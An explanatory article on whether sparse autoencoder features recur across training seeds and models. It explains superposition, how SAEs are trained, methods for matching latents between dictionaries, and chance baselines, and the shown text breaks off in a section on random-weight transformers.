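# Do sparse dictionary features recur across models and training runs?

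## What is a sparse dictionary feature, and what would it mean for one to recur?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a snapshot of that activity, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called its dictionary. Many of these directions have a plain meaning. For example, in a language model, one direction enters the sum when the text is in Arabic script, and another when it is a DNA sequence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, use such dictionaries as inventories of what a model represents.

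A feature dictionary is more useful if a second attempt produces the same features. Researchers can test this by training the second dictionary from a different random seed, with more features, or on a different model.

### Why neurons are hard to compare

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Neurons are the obvious unit to compare between two networks, but the comparison is difficult because most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a second model has a neuron for Korean text and cooking recipes, there is no sensible answer to whether it is the same neuron.

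The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An *n*-dimensional space can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. An active feature then looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this interference does little harm when features are rare, because they are seldom active together.

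Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they consider one on/off neuron that has to help predict the next token from four equally likely features, each with its own correct token. Firing for one feature gives a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, while firing for two gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. So finding readable features with SAEs does not prove that a fixed list of features was already packed inside the model.

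A further problem is that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, and most SAEs are trained on it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about word embeddings. If you multiply the embedding vectors by an invertible matrix and fold its inverse into the weights that follow, you get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. Comparing coordinate 12 in one model with coordinate 12 in another is therefore meaningless, even when both models compute exactly the same thing.

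### How an SAE works

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector **x** passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Each row of $W_e$ is an encoder direction, which scores how strongly one dictionary entry is present. ReLU turns negative scores into zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a decoder direction of length one, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ adds up those columns in proportion to the scores **f**. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. Training lowers the average over the data of

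$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, the sum of all the scores times a constant λ, penalizes using many entries at once. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on about 8 billion activation vectors.

A small example shows the effect of the second term. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three decoder directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be reconstructed perfectly in two ways. One uses the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total of 7. The other uses only the third, at strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the reconstruction that uses one direction.

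The encoder still has to compute that answer. If its directions copy the decoder's and the offsets are zero, the three scores are 3, 4 and 5, all positive, so the output is (6, 8), twice what it should be. Training therefore has to move the encoder directions away from the decoder directions. For instance, an encoder direction of (1, −0.75) scores zero on (3, 4) and still scores 1 on (1, 0). Bricken and colleagues saw in practice that entries with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart. Each entry thus has two vectors, and one of them could match across dictionaries better than the other.

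*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compares three common ways of enforcing sparsity. A ReLU SAE relies on the penalty just described. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, the toy encoder that copied the decoder would keep only the 5 and reconstruct (3, 4) exactly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry and sets any score below it to zero.

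### Latents and features

Researchers often use "feature" both for an entry in the dictionary and for what the entry stands for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) use "latent" for one unit of an SAE, with its encoder row and decoder direction, and "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent, whether or not a person can make sense of it. Strictly speaking, two dictionaries can share a feature but not a latent.

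In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, latent 3450 represents Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The number 3450 is arbitrary, because shuffling the encoder rows and the decoder columns in the same way renumbers the latents without changing the function the SAE computes. Any comparison of two dictionaries therefore needs a rule for matching their latents, and the choice of rule affects the result.

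Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature that is independent of any SAE. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Under that definition, recurrence is part of what makes something a feature, so a direction that appeared in only one network would hardly count.

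### Five things that can change

| What changes | What stays the same | Where a mismatch could come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary seed (the random number that starts the SAE's training) | The model, the text, the dictionary size | The SAE's training |
| Dictionary size or data | The model | The SAE's training, its number of latents, or the text it saw |
| Model seed (the random number that starts the model's training) | Architecture and training text | The model or the SAE |
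| Model size, family or architecture | Sometimes the training text | The model, its data, or the SAE |
| Training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) | The training run | What the model learned in between, or the SAE |

Comparing two models usually means training a separate SAE dictionary on each, so differences between the dictionaries can reflect both differences between the models and ordinary variation in SAE training. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random seed, but they then trained each dictionary on activations from different tokens. A latent with no match in the other dictionary might therefore reflect the model, the dictionary's initialization or the sample of text. To estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the models, we need to know how much two dictionaries trained on the same model disagree.

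### Same contents, different lists

We can't safely infer whether models have learned to represent the same things just from whether their dictionaries agree.

Suppose part of a model's activation space is a plane that encodes position on a map. One dictionary covers it with four latents: north, east, south and west. Another uses north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Both can represent every point exactly. The point three steps east and four north is 3 of "east" plus 4 of "north" in the first dictionary, and 4.95 of "north-east" plus 0.71 of "north-west" in the second. Yet no latent in one dictionary has an exact counterpart in the other. The closest pairs are 45 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.71.

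Which list an SAE learns depends on the data. If most positions lie due north, south, east or west of the centre, the first list gives smaller total scores, so the sparsity penalty favours it. If positions spread evenly in all directions, the two lists give the same total scores on average, and which one the SAE learns depends on the seed. In the second case the list is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the training objective do not fix a single answer. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from the general version of this fact, that a subspace of two or more dimensions has no unique set of perpendicular axes.

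Gerasimov and colleagues built this situation into artificial data, with 80 directions in general position and 20 more confined to a single plane in a 32-dimensional space. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly but mostly disagreed on the individual directions in the plane. This shows that the mechanism is enough to make dictionaries disagree, but not how much of the disagreement in real models it explains.

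A match between two dictionaries can also be misleading, because it may come from the text rather than from anything the models learned. In a network with random weights, every occurrence of the word "nature" enters as the same input vector, and the resulting activations may be similar enough for an SAE to give them a latent. Dictionaries trained on two such networks could therefore match on "nature" even though neither network has learned anything. Bricken and colleagues tested a single randomized network by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer and training a dictionary on the result. The dictionary contained many latents for single tokens, including "nature" and "file", while most of the others were hard to interpret. As a safeguard, they suggest checking how a latent affects the model's *output*. SAE training doesn't use the output, so a sensible effect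 there must come from the model and not from the text alone.

### Strong and weak recurrence

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality, and the distinction carries over well to dictionaries. Strong universality is the claim that models trained in similar ways all develop the same features and circuits (a circuit is a set of connected features that carries out some computation). Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the models, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

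Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, for example to find the single reordering of five objects that equals two given reorderings in succession. The networks consistently turned each reordering into a matrix, multiplied the matrices and read off the result. There is a known, finite list of suitable matrix forms, and every network used forms from that list. But which forms a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed and the training settings. The network they studied most closely relied on two of the six non-trivial forms. They took these results as good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

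Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the distinction to SAEs. They proposed that dictionaries from different models might contain different features but arrange them similarly, so that a rotation or a similar transformation would map one arrangement onto the other. As an example, they cite earlier work showing that the features for the months of the year lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

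A dictionary recurs in the strong sense if the same individual features come back, and in the weak sense if the same subspaces or the same relations among features do. The two map dictionaries above fail the strong test but meet both weak criteria, since they span the same plane and neighbouring features in each are at right angles.

Weak recurrence is the easier test to pass, and it is sometimes far too easy. Any 512 linearly independent directions span a 512-dimensional space, so two large dictionaries can share a subspace without having anything interesting in common. A shared subspace is informative only when it is much smaller than the full space.

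### What depends on the answer

Whether features recur matters partly because researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues wrote of being able to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Paulo and Belrose connect that hope to safety, since a complete list might make it possible to check a claim such as that a model will never lie. But if a dictionary trained with a second seed contains meaningful features that the first lacked, then finding no signs of deception in the first dictionary proves little. Paulo and Belrose found that two large dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and they conclude that a dictionary is better seen as a useful way to divide up activation space than as a universal list of features.

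Whether pooling dictionaries helps depends on why they differ. Two dictionaries may differ because each found part of a longer common list, much as the group networks each used part of a common menu. Training more dictionaries and pooling them should then bring the list closer to completion. Or they may differ as the two map dictionaries do, in which case pooling gives eight compass points where four were enough and adds no information about the plane.

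Recurrence also affects whether one laboratory can reuse another's findings. Suppose one laboratory labels a latent "Arabic script", tests it carefully and publishes the result, and a second laboratory trains its own dictionary. Under strong recurrence, the second laboratory can find the matching latent and reuse the label after a quick check. If only the subspace recurs, it can search the corresponding subspace but has to label the directions again. If only the relations recur, it needs to fit a mapping between the two spaces. Lan and colleagues suggest that such a mapping might even transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. However, their method for detecting shared relations begins by pairing individual features that fire on the same tokens, so even evidence for this weak kind of recurrence depends on some individual matches.

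## How is a feature in one dictionary matched to a feature in another?

Because the numbering of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose argue that a sound matching method should, at a minimum, find identical features in an SAE and a copy with its latents shuffled.

Index numbers can help match features when two SAEs start from the same random weights. Latent 1507, for example, begins training as the same direction in both SAEs and may still be similar at the end. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, was initialized with the same seed. Matches between SAEs with the same starting weights are weaker evidence that features recur than matches between SAEs with different ones.

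### Comparing directions

The simplest comparison uses only the weights. If two latents have decoder directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$, their decoder cosine is

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{b}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b}_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. One matrix multiplication gives the cosine for every pair with one latent from each dictionary, about 1.1 billion values for two dictionaries of 32,768. Researchers then choose a cutoff, most often 0.7, above which a pair counts as a match.

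A cosine cutoff of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, which is not very strict. Every latent in the two map dictionaries described earlier would pass. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two latents are much less likely to reach the cutoff by chance, but latents that reach it can still differ.

The same formula applied to encoder rows gives the encoder cosine. It can be lower than the decoder cosine because an encoder row depends on the other latents in its dictionary. In the earlier toy dictionary, the latent with decoder direction (1, 0) could use encoder direction (1, −0.75) because another latent covered the point (3, 4). In a dictionary without that other latent, a latent with the same decoder direction could use encoder direction (1, 0). These two latents would have a decoder cosine of 1 and an encoder cosine of 0.8.

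### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Once we have the cosines, we need a rule for turning them into matches. Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The nearest-neighbour rule takes the largest value in each row. It matches A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 to B3. The average of these maxima is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

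$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n_A} \sum_{i=1}^{n_A} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)$$

The mean of the maxima depends on the direction of comparison. It is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.667 starting from A, but 0.65 starting from B, where the maxima are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.25.

The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)})$$

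There are six ways to pair three latents with three others. The best pairing matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a mean of 0.65. At a cutoff of 0.7, two of A's three latents count as shared under both methods.

Nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching would disagree if the cosine between A2 and B2 were 0.65. Nearest neighbour would still count two shared latents, since A2 has a cosine of 0.80 with B1, but Hungarian matching would count only one. Which count is more useful depends on the question. If B1 represents the concepts of both A1 and A2, it's reasonable to say that neither concept is missing from B, but wrong to conclude that B has two latents corresponding to them. In the extreme case, nearest neighbour could match every latent in A to the same latent in B.

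Hungarian matching gives every latent a partner when the dictionaries are the same size, so it matches A3 to B3 even though their cosine is only 0.25. It can also split the closest pair to raise the total cosine. If one latent has cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with two latents in the other dictionary, and a second latent has cosines of 0.85 and 0.10 with the same two, keeping the 0.90 pair gives a total of 1.00, while splitting it gives 1.65.

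One-to-one matching also takes more time and memory than nearest-neighbour matching. Nearest-neighbour matching can process a few rows at a time, and doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples the work. The running time of standard Hungarian algorithms grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling multiplies the work by about eight. For two dictionaries of 131,072 latents, the table of cosines alone has 17 billion entries, or 69 gigabytes at four bytes each.

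Cost is one reason why Gerasimov and colleagues chose nearest neighbours for a study with 96 SAEs. The other is that they wanted a score for each latent. They took one SAE as an anchor and checked, for each of its latents, how many of the other *N* = 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least θ = 0.7. This gives an estimate of the latent's reappearance probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}^{(k)}_j) \geq \theta \right\}$$

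The bracketed condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, so a latent with a match in 76 of the 95 dictionaries scores 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it scores at least 0.95 and unstable if it scores at most 0.05.

For a single score for the whole dictionary, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

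$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)}) \right|$$

Despite its name, this measure averages cosines between decoder directions and doesn't use the latents' activations. Because it takes absolute values, opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is odd for SAEs, whose activations are never negative. If "north" and "south" had opposite directions, they would match perfectly despite their opposite meanings.

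Song and colleagues checked PW-MCC on artificial data, where the correct answer is known. They placed 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space, generated 50,000 points that each combined three of them, and trained SAEs from five seeds. During training, the SAEs' agreement with each other and with the true directions rose together and ended at similar values. This is decent evidence that PW-MCC tracks recovery of the true directions when the SAE has the right number of latents, but nobody knows the right number for a language model. SAEs that share a bias could also agree on the same wrong directions.

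An average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. A PW-MCC of 0.65 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.65, or that 60% of pairs are at 0.95 and the rest at 0.20. With a cutoff of 0.7, no latents would count as shared in the first case, and 60% would in the second. Paulo and Belrose found a split like the second case in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, where matched cosines fell into a high group and a low group.

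The choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching seems to matter little when both dictionaries come from the same model and have the same size. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents had the same cosine similarity with their match under both rules, and that the proportion of shared features was essentially unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents matched under each rule and found an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978. I expect larger differences between dictionaries of different sizes, where several latents in the larger one may resemble the same latent in the smaller.

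The cutoff matters more. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable features rose for every type of SAE they tested, although the types still ranked in broadly the same order. So percentages from studies with different cutoffs are not directly comparable.

### Agreeing on a partner

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions, and they count a feature as shared only if both runs pair the same two latents and both cosines are at least 0.7. When the two runs paired a latent with different partners, both cosines were usually low, so the cutoff alone would have excluded most of these latents.

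Agreement between encoder and decoder matching is much weaker evidence without a cosine cutoff. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, both on Gemma-2-2B. Encoder and decoder matching gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The average decoder cosine was 0.454. A partner is only the best one available under the one-to-one constraint, so it may not be a close match.

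Their examples, from a different type of SAE on the same model, show how poor such matches can be. In one pair with a middling cosine, the automatic description of one latent mentions medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner's mentions mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both descriptions mention comparative adjectives, such as those followed by "than".

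Two of the three example pairs also have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other). With at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Shared initial weights may therefore explain some of the agreement on partners.

### Comparing models with different coordinates

All of these methods assume that the two dictionaries describe the same activation space. But two models can behave identically and still use different coordinates, as in the earlier thought experiment about word embeddings. If one model represents a feature as (1, 0) and the other represents the same feature as (0, 1), the cosine between the two directions is zero.

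According to the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, the residual streams of two real transformers trained from different seeds also differ by a rotation that is statistically indistinguishable from a random one. If the models have different widths, the cosine between their feature vectors isn't defined, because a vector with 768 entries has no dot product with one that has 4,096.

For models of equal width, one remedy is to run both on the same text and find the rotation *R* that best maps the activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ of one model onto the activations $\mathbf{y}_t$ of the other:

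$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_t \lVert Q\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{y}_t \rVert^2$$

A Procrustes rotation $R$ aligns the first model's activation space with the second's. You can then compare feature $\mathbf{a}_i$ from the first model with feature $\mathbf{b}_j$ from the second by taking the cosine similarity between $R\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$, though a poor fit between the spaces will lower the cosines even for features that both models have.

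Layers of a single model are an intermediate case, because they read from the same residual stream but the activations change from layer to layer. The post *SAE feature matchmaking layer to layer* describes SAE Match, which pairs latents across layers using weights alone. It looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between decoder directions. For unit vectors, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so this also maximizes the total cosine. SAE Match rescales the weights using each latent's activation threshold, since latents in different layers can operate on different scales. However, its reported successes used Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed.

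### Comparing activations

Another way to avoid the coordinate problem is to compare *when* latents fire. Let $u_i(t)$ and $v_j(t)$ be the activations of two latents on token *t*. Their activation correlation is the Pearson correlation over a sample of tokens:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (u_i(t) - \bar{u}_i)(v_j(t) - \bar{v}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_i(t) - \bar{u}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_j(t) - \bar{v}_j)^2}}$$

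where the bars denote averages. The coordinates and widths of the two models drop out entirely.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used correlations between latent activations to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a model of similar size that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They recorded activations on 1 million tokens and scored each Pythia latent by its highest correlation with any Mamba latent. As with MMCS, several latents in one model can match the same latent in the other, and the result depends on which model you start from.

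Correlating features across two models requires comparing their activations on the same pieces of text. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer, so token 500 is the same piece of text for both. Models with different tokenizers divide text at different points, so a researcher has to align the pieces before correlating the features.

Rare latents are a bigger problem. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about ten times in a sample of 1 million. If two latents each fire only once, on the same token, their correlation is 1 whatever they represent. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Mamba's 24 layers, so each Pythia latent has about 590,000 candidates and many chances for a coincidental match.

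Correlation can also understate similarity because it depends on how strongly latents fire. Suppose two latents fire on the same two tokens in a long text and nowhere else, one with strengths 4 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 4. Their correlation is only about 0.47. When Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs, those with a correlation near 1 were mostly simple latents that fire on a single token. Latents for more complex patterns tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such pairs can share a theme but differ in which examples activate them most. A high cutoff on activation correlation would therefore favour simple features.

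Lan and colleagues also pair features by activation correlation before calculating SVCCA and RSA, two measures of whether whole sets of features are arranged similarly.

### Comparing contexts with optimal transport

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) relaxes the requirement that matched latents fire on the same tokens. It represents each latent by the contexts in which it fires most strongly and measures how similar those contexts are.

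For each latent, they take its *K* strongest activations and divide by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. They then describe each context by a vector in a shared reference space. To compare layers 12 and 13, for example, they can use layer 12's activations for both sets of contexts, since every token has an activation at each layer. The distance between latents *i* and *j* is the lowest cost of turning one weighted set of contexts into the other, known as a Wasserstein distance:

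$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \geq 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}$$

Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between context *p* of one latent and context *q* of the other, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved between them. The amounts moved from or to each context must add up to that context's weight.

Suppose latent A has contexts A1 and A2, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and latent B has contexts B1 and B2, with weights of 0.5 each. The distances are 0.1 from A1 to B1, 0.2 from A2 to B2, 0.9 from A1 to B2, and 0.8 from A2 to B1. The plan with the smallest total weighted distance moves 0.5 from A1 to B1, 0.25 from A2 to B2, and the remaining 0.25 from A1 to B2. The total is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.325.

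Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant doesn't affect the result, and two latents can be close even if their strongest contexts come from different sentences. However, the method requires a lot of computation, since each pair of latents needs *K*² distances and a small optimization, and it loses information about weaker activations.

To evaluate the method, Cao and colleagues had a language model caption each latent and classify whether the captions of matched latents were similar. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, it classified 58.6% of the optimal-transport matches as similar, against 20.4% for decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%. Decoder cosine may have done so much worse on Gemma because the Gemma SAEs were trained on the output of each layer's feed-forward block, while the GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream,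 which changes gradually between layers. The captions were based on the tokens that activate each latent, so the evaluation used much the same information as the optimal-transport method, which scored higher.

### Testing matches by their effects

Two latents can be similar by any of these measures and still affect the model differently. Researchers can test for this directly by replacing one latent with its match, or by removing each in turn and comparing the effects.

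Cao and colleagues tested their matches by replacing latents in one layer's reconstruction with their matches from another layer and measuring how well the model still predicted text. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the loss was nearly identical for optimal transport (2.74784) and decoder cosine (2.74774). Yet the language model used to compare captions had judged almost three times as many of the optimal-transport matches similar. Either the substitution test is too insensitive to tell good matches from bad ones, or similar captions are weak evidence that latents are interchangeable.

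Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that uses ablation and substitution to compare cosine and optimal-transport matching across seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports an ablation test on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and matched their latents by applying the Hungarian algorithm to the cosine similarities between their decoder vectors.

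To ablate a latent, Li subtracted its contribution from the activations at one layer and ran the rest of the encoder. If $\delta_i$ is the resulting change in the encoder's output and $\delta_{\pi(i)}$ is the change from ablating the latent's match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_{\pi(i)} - \delta_i \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}$$

with both sums over a set of held-out images. Identical effects give an error of 0, and a match whose ablation does nothing gives 1. Li counted a pair as passing if its error was at most 0.25, which allows, for example, an effect in the right direction but only half as large.

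The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. When Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, no pair passed. These percentages may not carry over to language models, especially since Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images.

Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 did not ensure that two features had a similar effect. In these three settings, a pair passed only if both cosines were above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. Li also copied SAEs, keeping every decoder direction the same but shuffling the encoder rows. None of the 640 pairs tested passed, although all had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

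Li's formula for the same error at the edited layer, before the rest of the encoder runs, helps explain this:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* is the cosine between the two latents' activations over all tokens, and *r* is the ratio of the match's overall activation size to the original's. If *r* = 1, *c* = 0.95 and *ρ* = 0.9, the error is 0.29, so the pair fails because its error is slightly above the 0.25 bound, even though both cosines look high.

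For any *c* and *ρ*, the lowest possible layer error is 1 − *c*²*ρ*². With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions. An error below 0.25 requires *cρ* to be at least 0.87. The usual cutoff can therefore identify related latents, but it is too low to show that one can replace the other. When Li fitted cutoffs to predict which pairs would pass the output test, the best combination was 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

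The layer error is a good substitute for the full test and takes much less compute, because it doesn't require running the later layers. With a bound of 0.25, it misclassified only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cosine cutoffs. However, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a fresh set of images, so later layers can amplify small differences.

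A latent might also fail because the other dictionary splits its role among several latents. Li tested this by building replacements from up to eight latents, and from a weighted sum of the whole second dictionary. In the half-width setting, the number of passing pairs rose only from 1,790 to 1,795 with up to eight latents, and to 1,852 with the weighted sum. Among latents whose match had a cosine of 0.7 or below on either side, Li made between 544 and 2,048 attempts per setting with weighted sums, and at most 11 passed. So for most of these latents, the second dictionary had no good replacement, even in combination.

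## How much agreement appears without shared learned structure?

Two dictionaries would agree to some extent even if the models they were trained on had learned nothing in common. Large dictionaries contain similar directions by chance, the same text can produce the same latents in untrained models, and SAEs that start from the same weights may end up similar. A percentage of shared features means little without an estimate of how much of it these effects could produce.

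### Chance

Take a latent's decoder direction and compare it with a random direction in *d* dimensions. The cosine averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√*d*, because the squares of a unit vector's *d* coordinates add up to one. Now compare the same latent with *F* random directions and keep the best cosine. The tail of a bell curve beyond *z* standard deviations shrinks roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, which falls to 1/*F* when *z* is √(2 ln *F*). The best cosine is therefore about

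$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

| Setting | Dimensions *d* | Latents *F* | Best cosine by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A very narrow model | 64 | 2,048 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 32,768 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 |

The formula gives slightly high values. A more careful calculation gives 0.42 for the narrow model and 0.15 for Pythia-160M. The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of latents, which enters the formula only through its logarithm.

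Chance matches are very unlikely at the usual cutoff of 0.7. Even in 64 dimensions, the probability that any of the 4.2 million pairs reaches it is about 1 in 5,000. Lower cutoffs are unreliable in narrow models, where a cutoff of 0.4 would count more than half of all random latents as shared. Chance similarity also inflates averages such as MMCS in narrow models. A score of 0.5 would be barely above chance in the narrow model but more than three times the chance level in Pythia-160M.

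These figures assume that directions spread evenly over the whole space. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two SAEs that both favour the high-variance directions will have higher cosines even if they share nothing else. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the *i*-th principal axis, a rough correction replaces *d* with an effective dimension:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

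If all the variance were spread evenly over 100 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the chance level would rise from 0.16 to 0.46, which makes middling cosines hard to interpret. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two Pythia-160M dictionaries, latents whose encoder and decoder directions were matched to different partners had an average cosine of 0.33. That is twice the chance level in 768 dimensions, but about the chance level in 190. Chance would produce cosines of 0.7 only if the effective dimension were a few dozen at most.

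Measures that compare whole sets of features also have a chance level. SVCCA reduces each set to its main directions, finds the weighted combinations that correlate best across the two sets, and averages those correlations. When Lan and colleagues paired features at random between two Pythia models, SVCCA averaged 0.05 for 228 features about time but 0.15 for 24 features about emotions. Combinations that correlate by accident are easier to find with fewer pairs, so a score for a small group of features needs a baseline from groups of the same size.

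### What the text contributes

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, they redrew every weight matrix, either including or excluding the embeddings, from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. Other copies used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that two occurrences of the same token had nothing in common.

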